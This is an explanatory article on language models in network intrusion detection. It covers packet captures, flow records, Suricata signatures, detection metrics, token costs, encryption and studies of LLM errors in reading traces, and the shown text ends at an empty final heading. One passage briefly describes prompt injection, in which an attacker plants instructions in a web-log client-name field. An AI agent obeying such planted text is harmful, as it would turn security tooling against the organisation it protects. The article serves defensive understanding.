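# Language models in intrusion detection: where summaries of network traffic help and where they cannot be trusted

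## What intrusion detection does and where language models enter it

Intrusion detection is the monitoring of computers and networks for signs of attack. An intrusion detection system is software that watches the traffic crossing a point in a network, or the activity on one machine, and raises an alert when something matches a known attack or looks abnormal. People then work out what each alert means. In the past few years, security teams have begun to use language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, in this work. They ask a model what a recording of traffic contains, whether the traffic is malicious, or how to summarize an alert for a colleague, and some let it run its own searches. How far a team can rely on the answer depends a good deal on whether anyone can check it against the original record, and some records keep much more than others.

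### One connection, from packet to closed ticket

Data crosses a network in packets, small blocks with a header (addresses and other delivery details) and often a payload (the content). A packet capture is a recorded copy of the packets that crossed some point in the network, often stored as a PCAP file. The *conn.log* page in the manual for Zeek, an open-source program that turns traffic into logs, uses one small capture as an example. In it, a machine with the internal address 192.168.4.76 connected to a web server at 31.3.245.133 on 5 June 2020 and requested the front page of testmyids.com. The packet carrying the request was 143 bytes long. The tool tshark, which decodes packets into readable text, prints about a hundred lines for it, mostly sequence numbers, checksums and timings, with the request near the bottom.

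A flow record is much shorter. It gives the addresses, ports, duration, and packet and byte counts of one conversation between two machines. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, 2013), the internet standard for exchanging such records, defines a flow as the packets that pass an observation point in a certain period and share common properties. These properties are traditionally the two addresses, the two ports and the transport protocol, which together identify one direction of a conversation. Zeek combines both directions in one record. Its record of this connection has nineteen fields and covers all ten packets, six from the client and four from the server, in about a quarter of a second, with 77 bytes of content going out and 295 coming back. One field holds the code ShADadFf, which gives the order of opening, data and closing, with capital letters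 for the client's steps and lowercase letters for the server's.

Zeek also logs the web request in *http.log*, which records the client as curl, a command-line download program, and the server's answer as "200 OK" with 39 bytes of plain text. Both records carry the same identifier, so an analyst can match them, but neither contains the text of the reply. In a later capture of the same site, from March 2026, the reply is again 39 bytes long and reads `uid=0(root) gid=0(root) groups=0(root)`. The Unix command `id` prints this line for root, the administrator account (the manual attributes it to a different command, `uname -a`). An intruder who has just broken into a server may run `id` to find out what the stolen account can do, so the line is reasonable to watch for. The site exists to send this line so that people can test their detection.

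Suricata, another open-source intrusion detection system, has a rule for this line. Suricata's *Quickstart guide* shows the resulting alert, which contains a rule number, the name "GPL ATTACK_RESPONSE id check returned root", a classification ("Potentially Bad Traffic"), a priority of 2, and the addresses and ports of both machines. Suricata's *Eve JSON Format* describes a more detailed alert record with a flow identifier, which links the alert to the other logs of the same connection.

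Alerts go to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which tier 1 analysts triage alerts, tier 2 analysts investigate the cases that tier 1 passes on, and tier 3 analysts do forensics and hunt for threats that raised no alert. Triage means deciding whether an alert is a real attack, a false alarm or in need of more investigation. For the test alert, this might take a few minutes. The analyst finds the web log entry, sees a request for testmyids.com from a command-line tool, and asks the owner of 192.168.4.76, who confirms that it was a test. The analyst records this in the ticket, the case record for the alert, and closes it as a false alarm.

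If one of the organisation's own web servers had sent the same line to an outside address instead, an intruder might be running commands on that server as administrator. The analyst would then pass the case to incident handlers. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes their work as verifying that an incident has occurred, collecting and analysing the evidence, limiting the damage, finding the root cause and restoring operations.

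The flow record of this connection looks like that of any other small web request, so neither a person nor a language model could tell from it alone that anything was odd. The web log adds the name of the site, which is a strong hint. The text that set off the alert is only in the packet capture, and encryption would have hidden it there too.

### Signatures and anomalies

Scarfone and Mell (2007), in *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, define a signature as a pattern that corresponds to a known threat. Suricata's *Rules Format* explains that a rule consists of an action, a header and options. In Suricata's rule for the test line, the action and header are `alert ip any any -> any any`, which means raise an alert on any internet traffic, from any address and port to any other. The option `content:"uid=0|28|root|29|"` limits the alerts to traffic that contains the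 eleven characters `uid=0(root)`, with 28 and 29 as the hexadecimal codes for the two parentheses. The rule would also match an unencrypted web page that merely quotes the line. Signatures work well on known attacks and poorly on new or disguised ones. Scarfone and Mell give the example of a rule for an attachment named "freepics.exe", which an attacker defeats by renaming the file "freepics2.exe". They also write that signature methods cannot pair a request with its response, but Suricata now has rules that match the two together, and rules that store a result for a later rule to use. NIST retired a draft revision of the guide without issuing a final one. Signature systems remain in wide use. Feng and Sakurai (2025), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, found that Snort and Suricata often serve as the core detection engines of large modern installations.

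Anomaly detection starts from a profile of normal activity and raises an alert on large departures from it. In Scarfone and Mell's example, web traffic takes up 13% of the bandwidth at an organisation's internet connection during working hours, and the system alerts an administrator when the share rises well above that. The method needs no description of an attack, so it can catch new ones. It also flags a good deal of harmless activity. If a monthly maintenance job moves large files and did not run while the system was building its profile, its next run will probably look like an attack. A profile that adjusts itself over time avoids some of these false alarms, but an attacker can exploit the adjustment by starting with a little malicious activity and increasing it slowly. Analysts also find it hard to tell why an anomaly alert fired, because many events may have contributed to it, whereas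 a signature alert comes from a rule they can read.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Experiments on intrusion detectors often use the same four measures, whether the detector is a rule set, a statistical profile or a language model. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 connections, 100 of which are attacks.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

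Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector finds, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The 20 it misses are false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real attacks, 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything.

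The term "false positive rate" is confusing because some people use it for the share of alerts that are false, which is 36% in this example. Ndichu and colleagues instead divide by the number of harmless items, which gives the 5% above. An analyst notices the 36%, which rises as attacks become rarer, even if the detector does not change. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, although a missed attack and a wasted quarter of an hour are seldom equally serious. Accuracy, the share of all items labelled correctly, is 93.5% here, but a detector that never raised an alert would reach 90%.

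### What a language model does with such records

A language model takes in text and produces text one token at a time. A token is a short string of characters. A common English word is often a single token, while an internet address or a run of hexadecimal digits usually takes several, so network data uses up tokens quickly. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. One decoded packet of about a hundred lines fits easily, but an hour of traffic on a busy network does not, so somebody has to choose what the model receives.

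A hallucination is a statement by a model that the evidence it was given does not support, for example that 192.168.4.76 downloaded a malicious program from testmyids.com. An omission is something important in the evidence that a summary leaves out, such as the name of the site. Unlike a signature, which gives the same result every time, a model may answer the same question differently on a second attempt, because its output can be inherently random (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*).

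Yang and colleagues sort the uses of language models in intrusion detection into processor, detector, explainer and controller roles. These correspond roughly to reading facts from a capture, deciding whether traffic is malicious, summarising findings, and investigating with tools, though the processor role, for example, also includes generating artificial traffic to train other detectors.

Reading facts from a capture means answering questions that have one right answer, such as which machine asked for testmyids.com and how many bytes came back. Anyone with tshark and the capture can check a single fact quickly, so an error does little harm if somebody checks. If nobody does, the SOC may disconnect the wrong machine and leave the compromised one running. Claims of completeness, such as "no other machine contacted the site", are more dangerous because the analyst has to search the whole capture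 to confirm them, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

A model that decides whether traffic is malicious can make two kinds of mistake, with very different consequences. A false positive takes up an analyst's time, and enough of them wear the team down until people start to skim. A false negative produces no alert or ticket, so people may never notice the mistake. Scarfone and Mell note that reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, and that many organisations accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks. A model that does triage can also close an alert that a rule had raised correctly, which leaves the organisation worse off than with the rule alone.

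Summarising is safer in one respect, because a careful reader can check the summary against the logs and find invented details. An omission is harder to catch, since nothing in the text shows what is missing. If a summary of the test alert leaves out the name of the site, a drill looks like a break-in and tier 2 loses an hour. If a summary of the more serious case leaves out that the organisation's own server sent the line, an analyst may close a real break-in as a test.

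For investigation, a SOC uses an agent, a language model that works in steps and can run tools such as queries and programs. The agent might look up the connection, search for other traffic from the same machine, and choose its next query from the result. An early mistake then affects every later step, yet the final report can still read well. The risk is greater if the agent may also act on its findings. Yang and colleagues expect such systems to isolate machines and block addresses automatically, and with that permission a mistaken conclusion can take a working service offline before anyone has read it. Attackers also write some of the text that the agent reads. For example, the sender chooses the client program name that appears in a web log, and could fill it with instructions aimed at the model, which is known as prompt injection.

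### Safety-critical networks

A system is safety-critical when its failure can injure people or stop an essential service. Many are what NIST calls operational technology, meaning programmable systems that interact with the physical environment, such as industrial control, transport and building automation systems. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) covers their particular needs for performance, reliability and safety.

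In a water utility, for example, controllers at a pumping station take commands over a network to start and stop the pumps. If a detector misses an intruder's command to stop them, a town may lose its water supply. A false positive can do similar damage if the system blocks traffic automatically, because the block may cut operators off from the pumps. In an office, a false positive would interrupt someone's web access for a few minutes. Hospital ventilation controls raise the same problem as the pumps on a smaller scale.

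An attack on an industrial plant can begin on the organisation's business network. In one of NIST's example incidents, an attacker breaks into that network, steals credentials, and uses them to instruct industrial control systems to shut down or destroy critical components. An alert about an office laptop can therefore be the first sign of an attack on the plant, and whoever triages it, person or model, needs to know that the business and control networks connect. Detection tools may also need to be configured for the control network. Suricata, for example, can decode Modbus and DNP3, two protocols common in industrial control, but its support for both is off by default.

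## How much traffic a model can see

A language model receives network traffic as text produced by another program, often tshark. The program decodes the packets, somebody chooses which ones to keep, and the program writes those out. Each step discards information that the model cannot recover.

### From packets to text

Gosálvez-White, Magán-Carrión and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Network Traces?*, gave models the same traffic in two forms. The first comes from the command `tshark -n -r capture.pcapng -T tabs`, which prints one line per packet with a frame number, a time, the two addresses, the protocol, the length and a short description. Without the frame number and time, the line for the request to testmyids.com would be roughly:

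```
192.168.4.76 → 31.3.245.133   HTTP   143   GET / HTTP/1.1
```

The second form lists header fields that the researchers chose in advance, one protocol at a time. Cui, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *TrafficLLM*, write packets in a similar way, as pairs of field name and value. For the same packet the list would include:

```
ip.len: 129, ip.proto: 6, ip.src: 192.168.4.76, ip.dst: 31.3.245.133,
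tcp.dstport: 80, tcp.len: 77
```

The one-line form shows that the packet is a web request, but leaves out the ports and the name of the site. The field list gives the port and the exact sizes (protocol 6 is TCP), but if it stops at the IP and TCP headers, it does not show what the 77 bytes of content were. The one-line description of the reply would give the status "200 OK" but omit the text `uid=0(root)`, which set off Suricata's rule. A model with only these two forms could not find the reason for the alert.

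Small choices in the conversion can matter a good deal. Gosálvez-White and colleagues built their TCP view from TCP fields alone, which left out IP addresses because they belong to a different layer. Two simultaneous connections on the same ports therefore looked alike, and the researchers attribute some of the models' mistakes in following TCP sessions to this.

Flow records are even shorter and omit the pauses between packets, so a person typing commands and a program sending the same number of bytes over the same period can produce identical counts.

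Some systems keep the same traffic in several forms. *An LLM-Powered AI Agent Framework for Holistic IoT Traffic Interpretation* (Worae and Mastorakis, 2025) describes Revelation, a system for networks of connected devices. Revelation turns a capture into Zeek logs, packet-by-packet records and flow summaries, stores them in a searchable index, and fetches the pieces that seem relevant to each question. It also strips out payload bytes that look random, to save tokens. This loses little when the bytes are encrypted, but if the traffic uses a protocol that tshark cannot decode, they may be the only evidence there is.

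### Formats made for models

Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, are mostly trained on ordinary prose and handle network data badly. In an example from Cui and colleagues, the tokenizer of ChatGLM2, an open model from 2023, breaks the word "checksum" into three pieces and an internet address into single digits. They trained a new tokenizer on traffic written as text that keeps common field names and values whole. The new tokenizer cut one packet from 1,405 tokens to 690, and the average from about 1,445 to 699.

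TrafficLLM then trains an existing model in two stages. The model first learns to recognise the task, such as detecting malware or identifying an application, from an analyst's instruction. It then learns the traffic patterns for each task, storing them in a separate set of added parameters. When Cui and colleagues trained Llama 2 on mixed traffic data for three tasks at once, average accuracy was 10.2%, compared with 95.0% for two-stage training.

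Cui and colleagues report an F1 of 0.9875 for detection and 0.9483 for generating artificial traffic, across 229 types of traffic. They hid addresses and ports in the detection tests so the model could not memorise which machines were malicious. However, the training and test examples came from the same public collections, so the detection score mostly measures how well the model sorts familiar kinds of traffic. The detection input was also limited to 3,072 tokens, or about four average packets. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would handle an hour of mixed traffic, or how accurately it could describe what happened in it.

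PCAP-LM (Marjou, Tami and Jaffeux-Cheniout, 2026) is a compact text format for answering questions about a capture. It is organised by flow, combines a summary of each flow with a shortened description of how its packets behaved, and needs no special tokenizer. Gosálvez-White and colleagues report that models answered questions about encrypted downloads over 4G and 5G more accurately from PCAP-LM than from the beginning of ordinary tshark output, cut to the same number of tokens. Part of the advantage may come from PCAP-LM covering more of the download. Large downloads are also repetitive and easy to condense, so a break-in that depends on one odd packet would be a harder test.

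Another approach is to train a model on the packets themselves. CableLabs (2025), the cable industry's research laboratory, first gave an ordinary language model network measurements as text, then trained its own model on raw packets, treating each packet as a sentence. Raw packets still lack some information, such as their arrival time, which the capturing program records separately. Huang and Yang (2026), in *Where Do Flow Semantics Reside?*, discuss models that learn by filling in hidden bytes of encrypted traffic. These models' accuracy falls from over 90% to under 47% when researchers freeze what they learned this way instead of adjusting it on labelled examples. Huang and Yang blame the conversion of traffic into a plain string of bytes, which loses the meaning of the protocol's fields and makes the model predict fields that are random.

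### Tokens per second

Little of a busy link's traffic fits into a model's context window. In the experiments of Gosálvez-White and colleagues, a packet line took about 60 tokens for Llama 3.1 and about 86 for Qwen 2.5, which splits text differently. A full 1-gigabit-per-second link carries 125 million bytes a second. If the average packet is 800 bytes, that is 156,250 packets a second, or about 9.4 million tokens at 60 tokens each. Llama 3.1's window of 131,072 tokens could hold about 14 milliseconds of this traffic, and a window of a million tokens could hold about 107 milliseconds.

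The table shows the same calculation for other forms. The last row is based on assumed values of 100 packets for an average connection and 150 tokens for its flow record.

| Form | Tokens per packet | Traffic in 131,072 tokens | Traffic in 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fields, ChatGLM2's tokenizer | 1,445 | 0.6 ms | 4.4 ms |
| All fields, TrafficLLM's tokenizer | 699 | 1.2 ms | 9.2 ms |
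| One line per packet | 60 | 14 ms | 107 ms |
| Flow records | 1.5 | 0.56 s | 4.3 s |

The packet size is a reasonable guess for web traffic. EventHelix, a maker of network analysis software, examined a page-load capture in which 12,232 packets averaged 896 bytes. At 60 tokens a line, that capture would need about 730,000 tokens, nearly six times Llama 3.1's context window. Some attacks consist of much smaller packets. A flood of 100-byte packets on the same link would produce 75 million tokens a second, so the model could read a smaller share of the traffic during such an attack.

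Reading speed is also a limit. A model that could read 10,000 tokens a second would need 100 seconds to read a million tokens, which represent about a tenth of a second of traffic. An organisation would need more than 900 copies of the model running at once to keep up.

The cost is also prohibitive. *PLUME* (2026), a paper on models for Wi-Fi traffic, gives OpenAI's price for GPT-5.2 in February 2026 as $1.75 per million input tokens. Newer models have different prices, but the figure gives an idea of the scale. At that rate, reading every packet line on the link would cost about $16 a second, or $1.4 million a day, for input alone. Using flow records, on the assumptions in the table, would reduce this to about $35,000 a day for a single link.

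A model cannot read every packet on a busy network, even with very short text for each one. *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (2026) describes a format for Wi-Fi captures that uses only 3 to 15 tokens per packet. At 3 tokens per packet, a full gigabit link would still produce almost half a million tokens a second. Longer context windows help with a single capture from one incident, but they do not let a model monitor the whole network packet by packet.

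### Choosing what the model reads

Something therefore has to select the traffic first. The simplest method is sampling. If a switch copies one packet in every thousand, the full link yields about 9,400 tokens a second, and a million-token window holds nearly two minutes of the sample. This may be enough to notice a flood, which has many packets, but it is nearly useless for finding a short connection. The test connection had ten packets, so the chance that any of them would reach the model is only about 1%, and the chance that the packet containing the `uid=0(root)` line would is 0.1%.

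Filters keep only traffic that matches a condition, such as a protocol or an address. The filtered views that Gosálvez-White and colleagues used cut the number of tokens by 58% to 64% on average and generally improved the answers. On the gigabit link, that would extend the 14 milliseconds to between 33 and 39. A useful filter for a real network has to be far stricter, and its writer has to guess in advance where the attack will be. An analyst who keeps only web traffic, for instance, will miss an intruder who hides outgoing data in DNS queries, the lookups that turn site names into addresses.

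Existing alerts are usually the most practical way to select traffic. When Suricata raises an alert, a script can use the flow identifier to fetch the connection that caused it. The test connection has ten packets, or about 600 tokens, which any current model can easily process. However, the model never receives attacks that the rules missed. In the earlier example of 1,000 connections, a model that reads only the 125 alerts might remove every false alarm, but it cannot raise recall above 80% because 20 attacks triggered no alert. If it wrongly dismisses a real attack, recall falls below 80%.

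Some selection happens without the analyst noticing. Gosálvez-White and colleagues ran their models in Ollama, which cut any prompt too long for the context window to half the window's size. A capture a quarter longer than the window would have lost more than half of its content, and the model would still have produced an answer from the rest. The researchers left those runs out of their results. PacketSafari, a packet analysis service, compresses captures before sending them to a model. If the result is still too large, it leaves out the parts it ranks as less critical. Because it ranks them before the analysis, it could easily drop evidence of an unusual attack.

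A summary can only cover the traffic the model received. If a model reads one filtered minute of traffic and writes that it found no other suspicious connections, that may be accurate for that minute, but a hurried reader will probably assume it applies to the whole network. The SOC can make this mistake less likely by attaching to each summary the period covered, the filter used, and the number of packets before and after filtering. A script can count the packets, so nobody has to rely on the model for those numbers.

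The Wi-Fi system in *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* requires a packet number for every claim, and a program then checks that the packet exists in the capture. This check helps catch invented evidence, but it cannot detect that a filter removed a relevant packet.

### What encryption hides

Most traffic is encrypted, so even a complete capture shows a model only part of what was sent. *Practical Deployment of LLMs for Network Traffic Classification* (2025), from the French national institute for nuclear and particle physics (IN2P3), puts the encrypted share of internet traffic at more than 90% as of 2023. It also cites a report by the security company Zscaler, in which 87.2% of the threats that enterprises blocked between October 2023 and September 2024 arrived over encrypted connections. That figure covers only detected threats, but it suggests that attackers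 use encryption about as much as everyone else does.

Most web traffic uses TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser. TLS encrypts the content of a connection but leaves the addresses, ports, packet sizes and timing visible. A connection starts with a handshake, in which the two machines exchange messages to agree on keys. According to slides from SharkFest (2024), the conference for users of the Wireshark packet analyser, the handshake is readable in versions up to TLS 1.2 and only partly readable in TLS 1.3. An observer can also see how long each side takes to respond and which one closes the connection.

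The client's opening message usually includes the name of the site it wants, because one address may host many sites. *CenShaper* (2026), a paper on evading censorship, reports that this name appeared in 99.8% of the TLS 1.3 connections and 97.7% of the TLS 1.2 connections it analysed. If testmyids.com had used TLS, a model could still have learned which site the machine contacted, and would probably have recognised a test. However, malware can supply a false name, because the name comes from the client. The newer TLS Encrypted Client Hello standard hides the real name and shows an observer only a general one, such as that of the hosting company.

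The sizes and timing of packets can reveal a lot about a connection. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) studied encrypted connections to online AI services. The researchers calculated 176 statistics for each recording from the direction, length and arrival time of its packets, and could use such patterns to tell which of ten AI models was answering. The type of question also affected the timing. Similar methods can suggest that a connection is a video call, a file upload or malware checking in with its operator. These inferences rest on resemblance, and an attacker can imitate normal traffic. Some programs in *CenShaper* imitate it by copying a browser's opening message.

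A model cannot read the content of encrypted traffic. *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic* (2026) measured the entropy of encrypted payloads, meaning how unpredictable each byte is, at 7.95 to 7.97 bits per byte. Completely random data would have 8. A more capable model would not help, because without the key the bytes give no usable clue to the content. Suppose an office laptop uploads 4 gigabytes to a file-sharing site at three in the morning. A model can correctly report the time, the amount and probably the name of the site. If it adds that the laptop sent customer records, that is a hallucination, even if it turns out to be true. The analyst would have to examine the laptop to find out what it sent.

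A SOC can give a model the content of encrypted traffic only by decrypting it first. Many organisations route web traffic through a proxy that decrypts it for inspection, so passwords and private messages may also end up in the model's input. Another way is to save the keys on one of the two communicating machines. In the tests for *Layered Performance Analysis of TLS 1.3 Handshakes* (2026), the software exported each session's keys along with the packet capture, and a script then used them to decrypt the traffic. TLS 1.3 creates new keys for each connection, so a SOC that did not save them at the time usually cannot decrypt the recording after a break-in.

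## Reading facts from a packet capture

A model can wrongly answer questions such as which address a machine contacted or how many connections failed, even when the whole trace fits in the context window and the model has all the evidence it needs. Gosálvez-White and colleagues tested this most directly, by asking models questions that a program could also answer exactly.

### Nineteen questions about one capture

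The traffic came from CICIDS2017, a public dataset of normal and attack traffic from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity. The researchers took the first 50,000 packets from Monday 3 July 2017, the only day in the dataset without attacks. They wrote four questions about IP, nine about TCP, three about UDP and three about ARP, which links IP addresses to hardware addresses on a local network. Some questions can be answered with values that appear in the packets, such as the hardware addresses. Others require totals or facts spread over several packets, such as the ports on which connections failed to open. The reference answers came from PyShark, a Python library that runs tshark.

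The models, all from 2024, were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. They ran in a compressed form that may reduce their accuracy somewhat. In each run, the trace started at a random packet and filled half, three quarters or all of the space available in the model's context window. Five runs of nineteen questions gave 95 answers for each combination of model, size and format.

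Another model, Llama 3.3, marked the answers. An answer was correct if it matched the reference completely, partial if it left something out or added something wrong, and incorrect if it had nothing right. A person independently marked 608 answers and agreed with Llama 3.3 on 95.1% of them. Llama 3.3 was stricter in 29 of the 30 disagreements, so the scores may be slightly low. However, these answers were about four laboratory traces of only 23 to 34 packets, and marking a long list of ports from a larger trace is probably harder.

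The table gives the percentages of correct, partial and incorrect answers for the best and worst models. The packet counts are from the first run and varied a little in the others.

| Model | Packets | One line per packet | Filtered by protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 183 | 60.0 / 22.1 / 17.9 | 58.9 / 28.4 / 12.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 269 | 43.1 / 26.3 / 30.5 | 52.6 / 28.4 / 18.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 363 | 39.0 / 31.6 / 29.5 | 46.3 / 27.4 / 26.3 |
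| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,087 | 6.3 / 40.0 / 53.7 | 4.2 / 42.1 / 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,549 | 3.2 / 34.7 / 62.1 | 7.4 / 38.9 / 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,046 | 4.2 / 26.3 / 69.5 | 6.3 / 33.7 / 60.0 |

The comparison between the two families is unfair. Llama 3.1 has a context window four times as large, so the researchers gave it about five times as many packets. Even the smallest Llama trace had more than twice as many packets as the largest Qwen trace. Qwen may be better at reading traces, or its task may have been easier because its traces were shorter.

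The drop in accuracy within a single model is more informative. When the trace doubled in length, Qwen 2.5 72B fell from 65% to 30% correct on the TCP and UDP questions but stayed at 87% on the ARP questions. Some questions are inherently harder on longer traces, because a complete list of ports has more entries and missing one makes the answer only partially correct.

Filtering by protocol often helped by turning incorrect answers into partial ones. With the largest traces, it cut Llama 3.1 70B's incorrect answers from 65% to 38%, but raised its correct answers only from 9.5% to 12.6%. The researchers also chose each filter to match the question, which an analyst can do only after working out which protocol holds the answer.

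### Ten packets by hand

A short invented trace shows why some questions are much harder than others. A TCP connection opens with a three-packet handshake in which the client sends a SYN, the server replies with a combined SYN and ACK, and the client sends an ACK. A machine that refuses or abandons a connection sends a reset (RST).

```
 1  10.0.0.5:50001 → 10.0.0.20:22     SYN
 2  10.0.0.5:50002 → 10.0.0.20:80     SYN
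 3  10.0.0.20:22   → 10.0.0.5:50001   RST, ACK
 4  10.0.0.5:50002 → 10.0.0.21:80     SYN
 5  10.0.0.20:80   → 10.0.0.5:50002   SYN, ACK
 6  10.0.0.5:50003 → 10.0.0.20:443    SYN
 7  10.0.0.5:50002 → 10.0.0.20:80     ACK
 8  10.0.0.20:443  → 10.0.0.5:50003   SYN, ACK
 9  10.0.0.5:50003 → 10.0.0.20:443    RST
10  10.0.0.5:50002 → 10.0.0.21:80     SYN
```

Suppose an analyst asks which machine 10.0.0.5 contacted on port 443. Packet 6 gives the answer, 10.0.0.20, and packets 8 and 9 repeat it. A model could miss any two of these packets and still answer correctly.

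To count the failed handshakes, the model has to sort all ten packets into connections and then follow each one to its end:

| Connection from 10.0.0.5 | Packets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0.0.20, port 22 | 1, 3 | Refused |
| 10.0.0.20, port 80 | 2, 5, 7 | Completed |
| 10.0.0.21, port 80 | 4, 10 | No answer, one repeated attempt |
| 10.0.0.20, port 443 | 6, 8, 9 | Answered, then reset by the client |

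Three handshakes failed. Overlooking packet 7 alone would change the answer to four. Counting resets gives two, because it misses the machine that never answered. Subtracting the two SYN-ACK replies from the five SYN packets gives the correct answer of three, but only because two mistakes cancel out. This method counts the unanswered connection twice and treats the one on port 443 as a success. An analyst who saw only the final number could not detect these mistakes.

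The two connections to port 80 use the same client port, 50002. In the study's TCP view, which had no IP addresses, they would look like a single connection that succeeded, and the number of failures would drop to two.

Even a careful reader has to interpret parts of a capture. The machine at 10.0.0.21 might have replied in an eleventh packet, after the recording stopped. The client's reset on port 443 is typical of a port scan, which tests whether ports are open without finishing the connection. An analyst who wants to know which ports are open would count that attempt as a success for the scanner.

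Models do much better when one or two packets contain the whole answer. In *Decoding BACnet Packets*, Sharma, Oba and colleagues (2024) had Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, summarise traffic in a protocol that controls ventilation, lighting and fire detection in buildings. People who knew the protocol rated the summaries of 19 packets 4.86 out of 5 for accuracy when the model had no reference material. When the model was also given extracts from the protocol's standard, chosen by an ordinary search method, accuracy fell to 4.6 because some of the extracts were irrelevant. With a better selection method, accuracy was 4.89 and the summaries were more informative.

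One of the published summaries still overstates what its packet shows. The packet contains only a request for an air conditioning system to set a server room's temperature to 100, but according to the summary, the system will do so. In another example, the packet after the request contains the device's refusal.

### Four kinds of mistake

Gosálvez-White and colleagues found four recurring kinds of mistake. One occurs when the right answer is "none". If the traffic contained no ARP packets, for instance, the filtered table was empty, and the models had been instructed in the prompt to answer "None". Three of the four models often gave the table's column names or invented values instead. Llama 3.1 8B made up ports and connections. This probably explains why filtering lowered Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy on the ARP questions from 87% to 67% with the largest traces. In security work "none" is a common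 and important answer, for example when an analyst asks whether any machine contacted a known malware address.

The models, including the larger ones, often miscounted when asked how many packets an address had sent and received, or which ports were the most common. In the ten-packet trace, 10.0.0.5 sent seven packets and received three. Such totals can matter in an investigation because a machine that sends far more than it receives may be leaking data.

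Some of the wrong answers came from models failing to merge repeated entries properly. The server ports that 10.0.0.5 contacted are 22, 80 and 443, but a model might list port 80 twice because two machines used it. The models also confused source and destination counts. Four packets in the trace went to port 80 and one came from it, so a model that ignores direction would report five packets sent to port 80.

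The fourth problem was connection state. Models sometimes confused client and server when a reset ended a connection, or reported completed handshakes in scan traffic where the target had refused or ignored the attempt. The main capture contained no attacks, so the scan errors probably come from the laboratory traces, two of which recorded port scans in only 32 and 34 packets. If so, the length of the capture did not cause them. In the ten-packet trace, such an error could lead an analyst to think that an intruder had reached the server's remote login service on port 22, when the server had refused the connection.

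Accuracy fell less on simple lookups, such as listing the IP addresses, as the traces grew. But even with the smallest traces, Qwen 2.5 72B was fully correct only 25% of the time on the four IP questions and partly correct 70% of the time. Older models varied widely on lookups in other data. Puhtila, Heino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Proficiency in Analyzing Privacy Aspects of Network Traffic*, asked four models to find the outside companies' addresses in browser recordings of web traffic. OpenAI's o1-preview was correct 88% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 34%.

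### Newer models

Gosálvez-White and colleagues did not test any model from 2025 or 2026, so the evidence on newer models comes from related tasks. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters correctly counted lists of up to 20 items every time. Counting a short list is therefore no longer a problem, and the difficulty in a ten-packet trace is knowing what to count.

Models still miscount longer lists. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models rows of identical items, such as the letter "a" separated by commas, and asked how many there were. Each model counted reliably up to some length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89. Letting models reason before answering did not raise the median, even though it typically used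 over 200 times as many tokens. Some of the wrong answers were exactly 100 too low, and a reader would have no reason to suspect them.

Packet lines should be easier to count than identical letters because each has its own number, so a model can list the numbers of the matching packets and count them. Dai and Fan found that models could keep track of values over much longer inputs when they could write the values down. The limits they found therefore do not carry over directly to packet captures, but they are a good reason not to trust a model's total from reading a thousand lines.

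Newer models also get connection states wrong. *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* gives examples from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. When a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to show that both know the password. One recording stopped after the second message. The model reported that the access point had rejected a wrong password, while the human expert rightly called the recording inconclusive. Another recording contained the fourth message but not the third, which meant that the exchange had succeeded and the recorder had missed a packet. In one run the model described the missing message as if it were present, and in another it identified the gap but reported that the exchange had failed.

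The Cisco researchers tested their system on 87 captures, using an F1 score to measure how well each diagnosis picked out the relevant packets. A single reading by the model scored 0.912, slightly above the human experts' 0.871, yet it missed packets critical to the diagnosis in 35% of cases. The model's reported confidence did little to identify these cases, because it was exactly 0.95 in 71% of all cases, easy or hard. Taking a majority vote among several answers lowered the score to 0.842. Many answers cautiously reported no problem, and the vote wrongly dismissed half of the confirmed failures. The score rose to 0.957 when a further step compared all the answers with the packets. That step could also use the experts' notes where they existed, so some of the gain may come from the notes.

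*RFCLLM* (Chen, Goldwasser and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) reports a related weakness. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the rules by which 16 network protocols move from one state to another. The models did better with a table of the rules than with the official text, but even with the correct table they had trouble finding routes of several steps between states. They had to list every possible route, which is harder than following one recorded connection, and their answers were limited to 1,000 tokens. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often a current model would misread an ordinary TCP handshake.

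### Letting a program count

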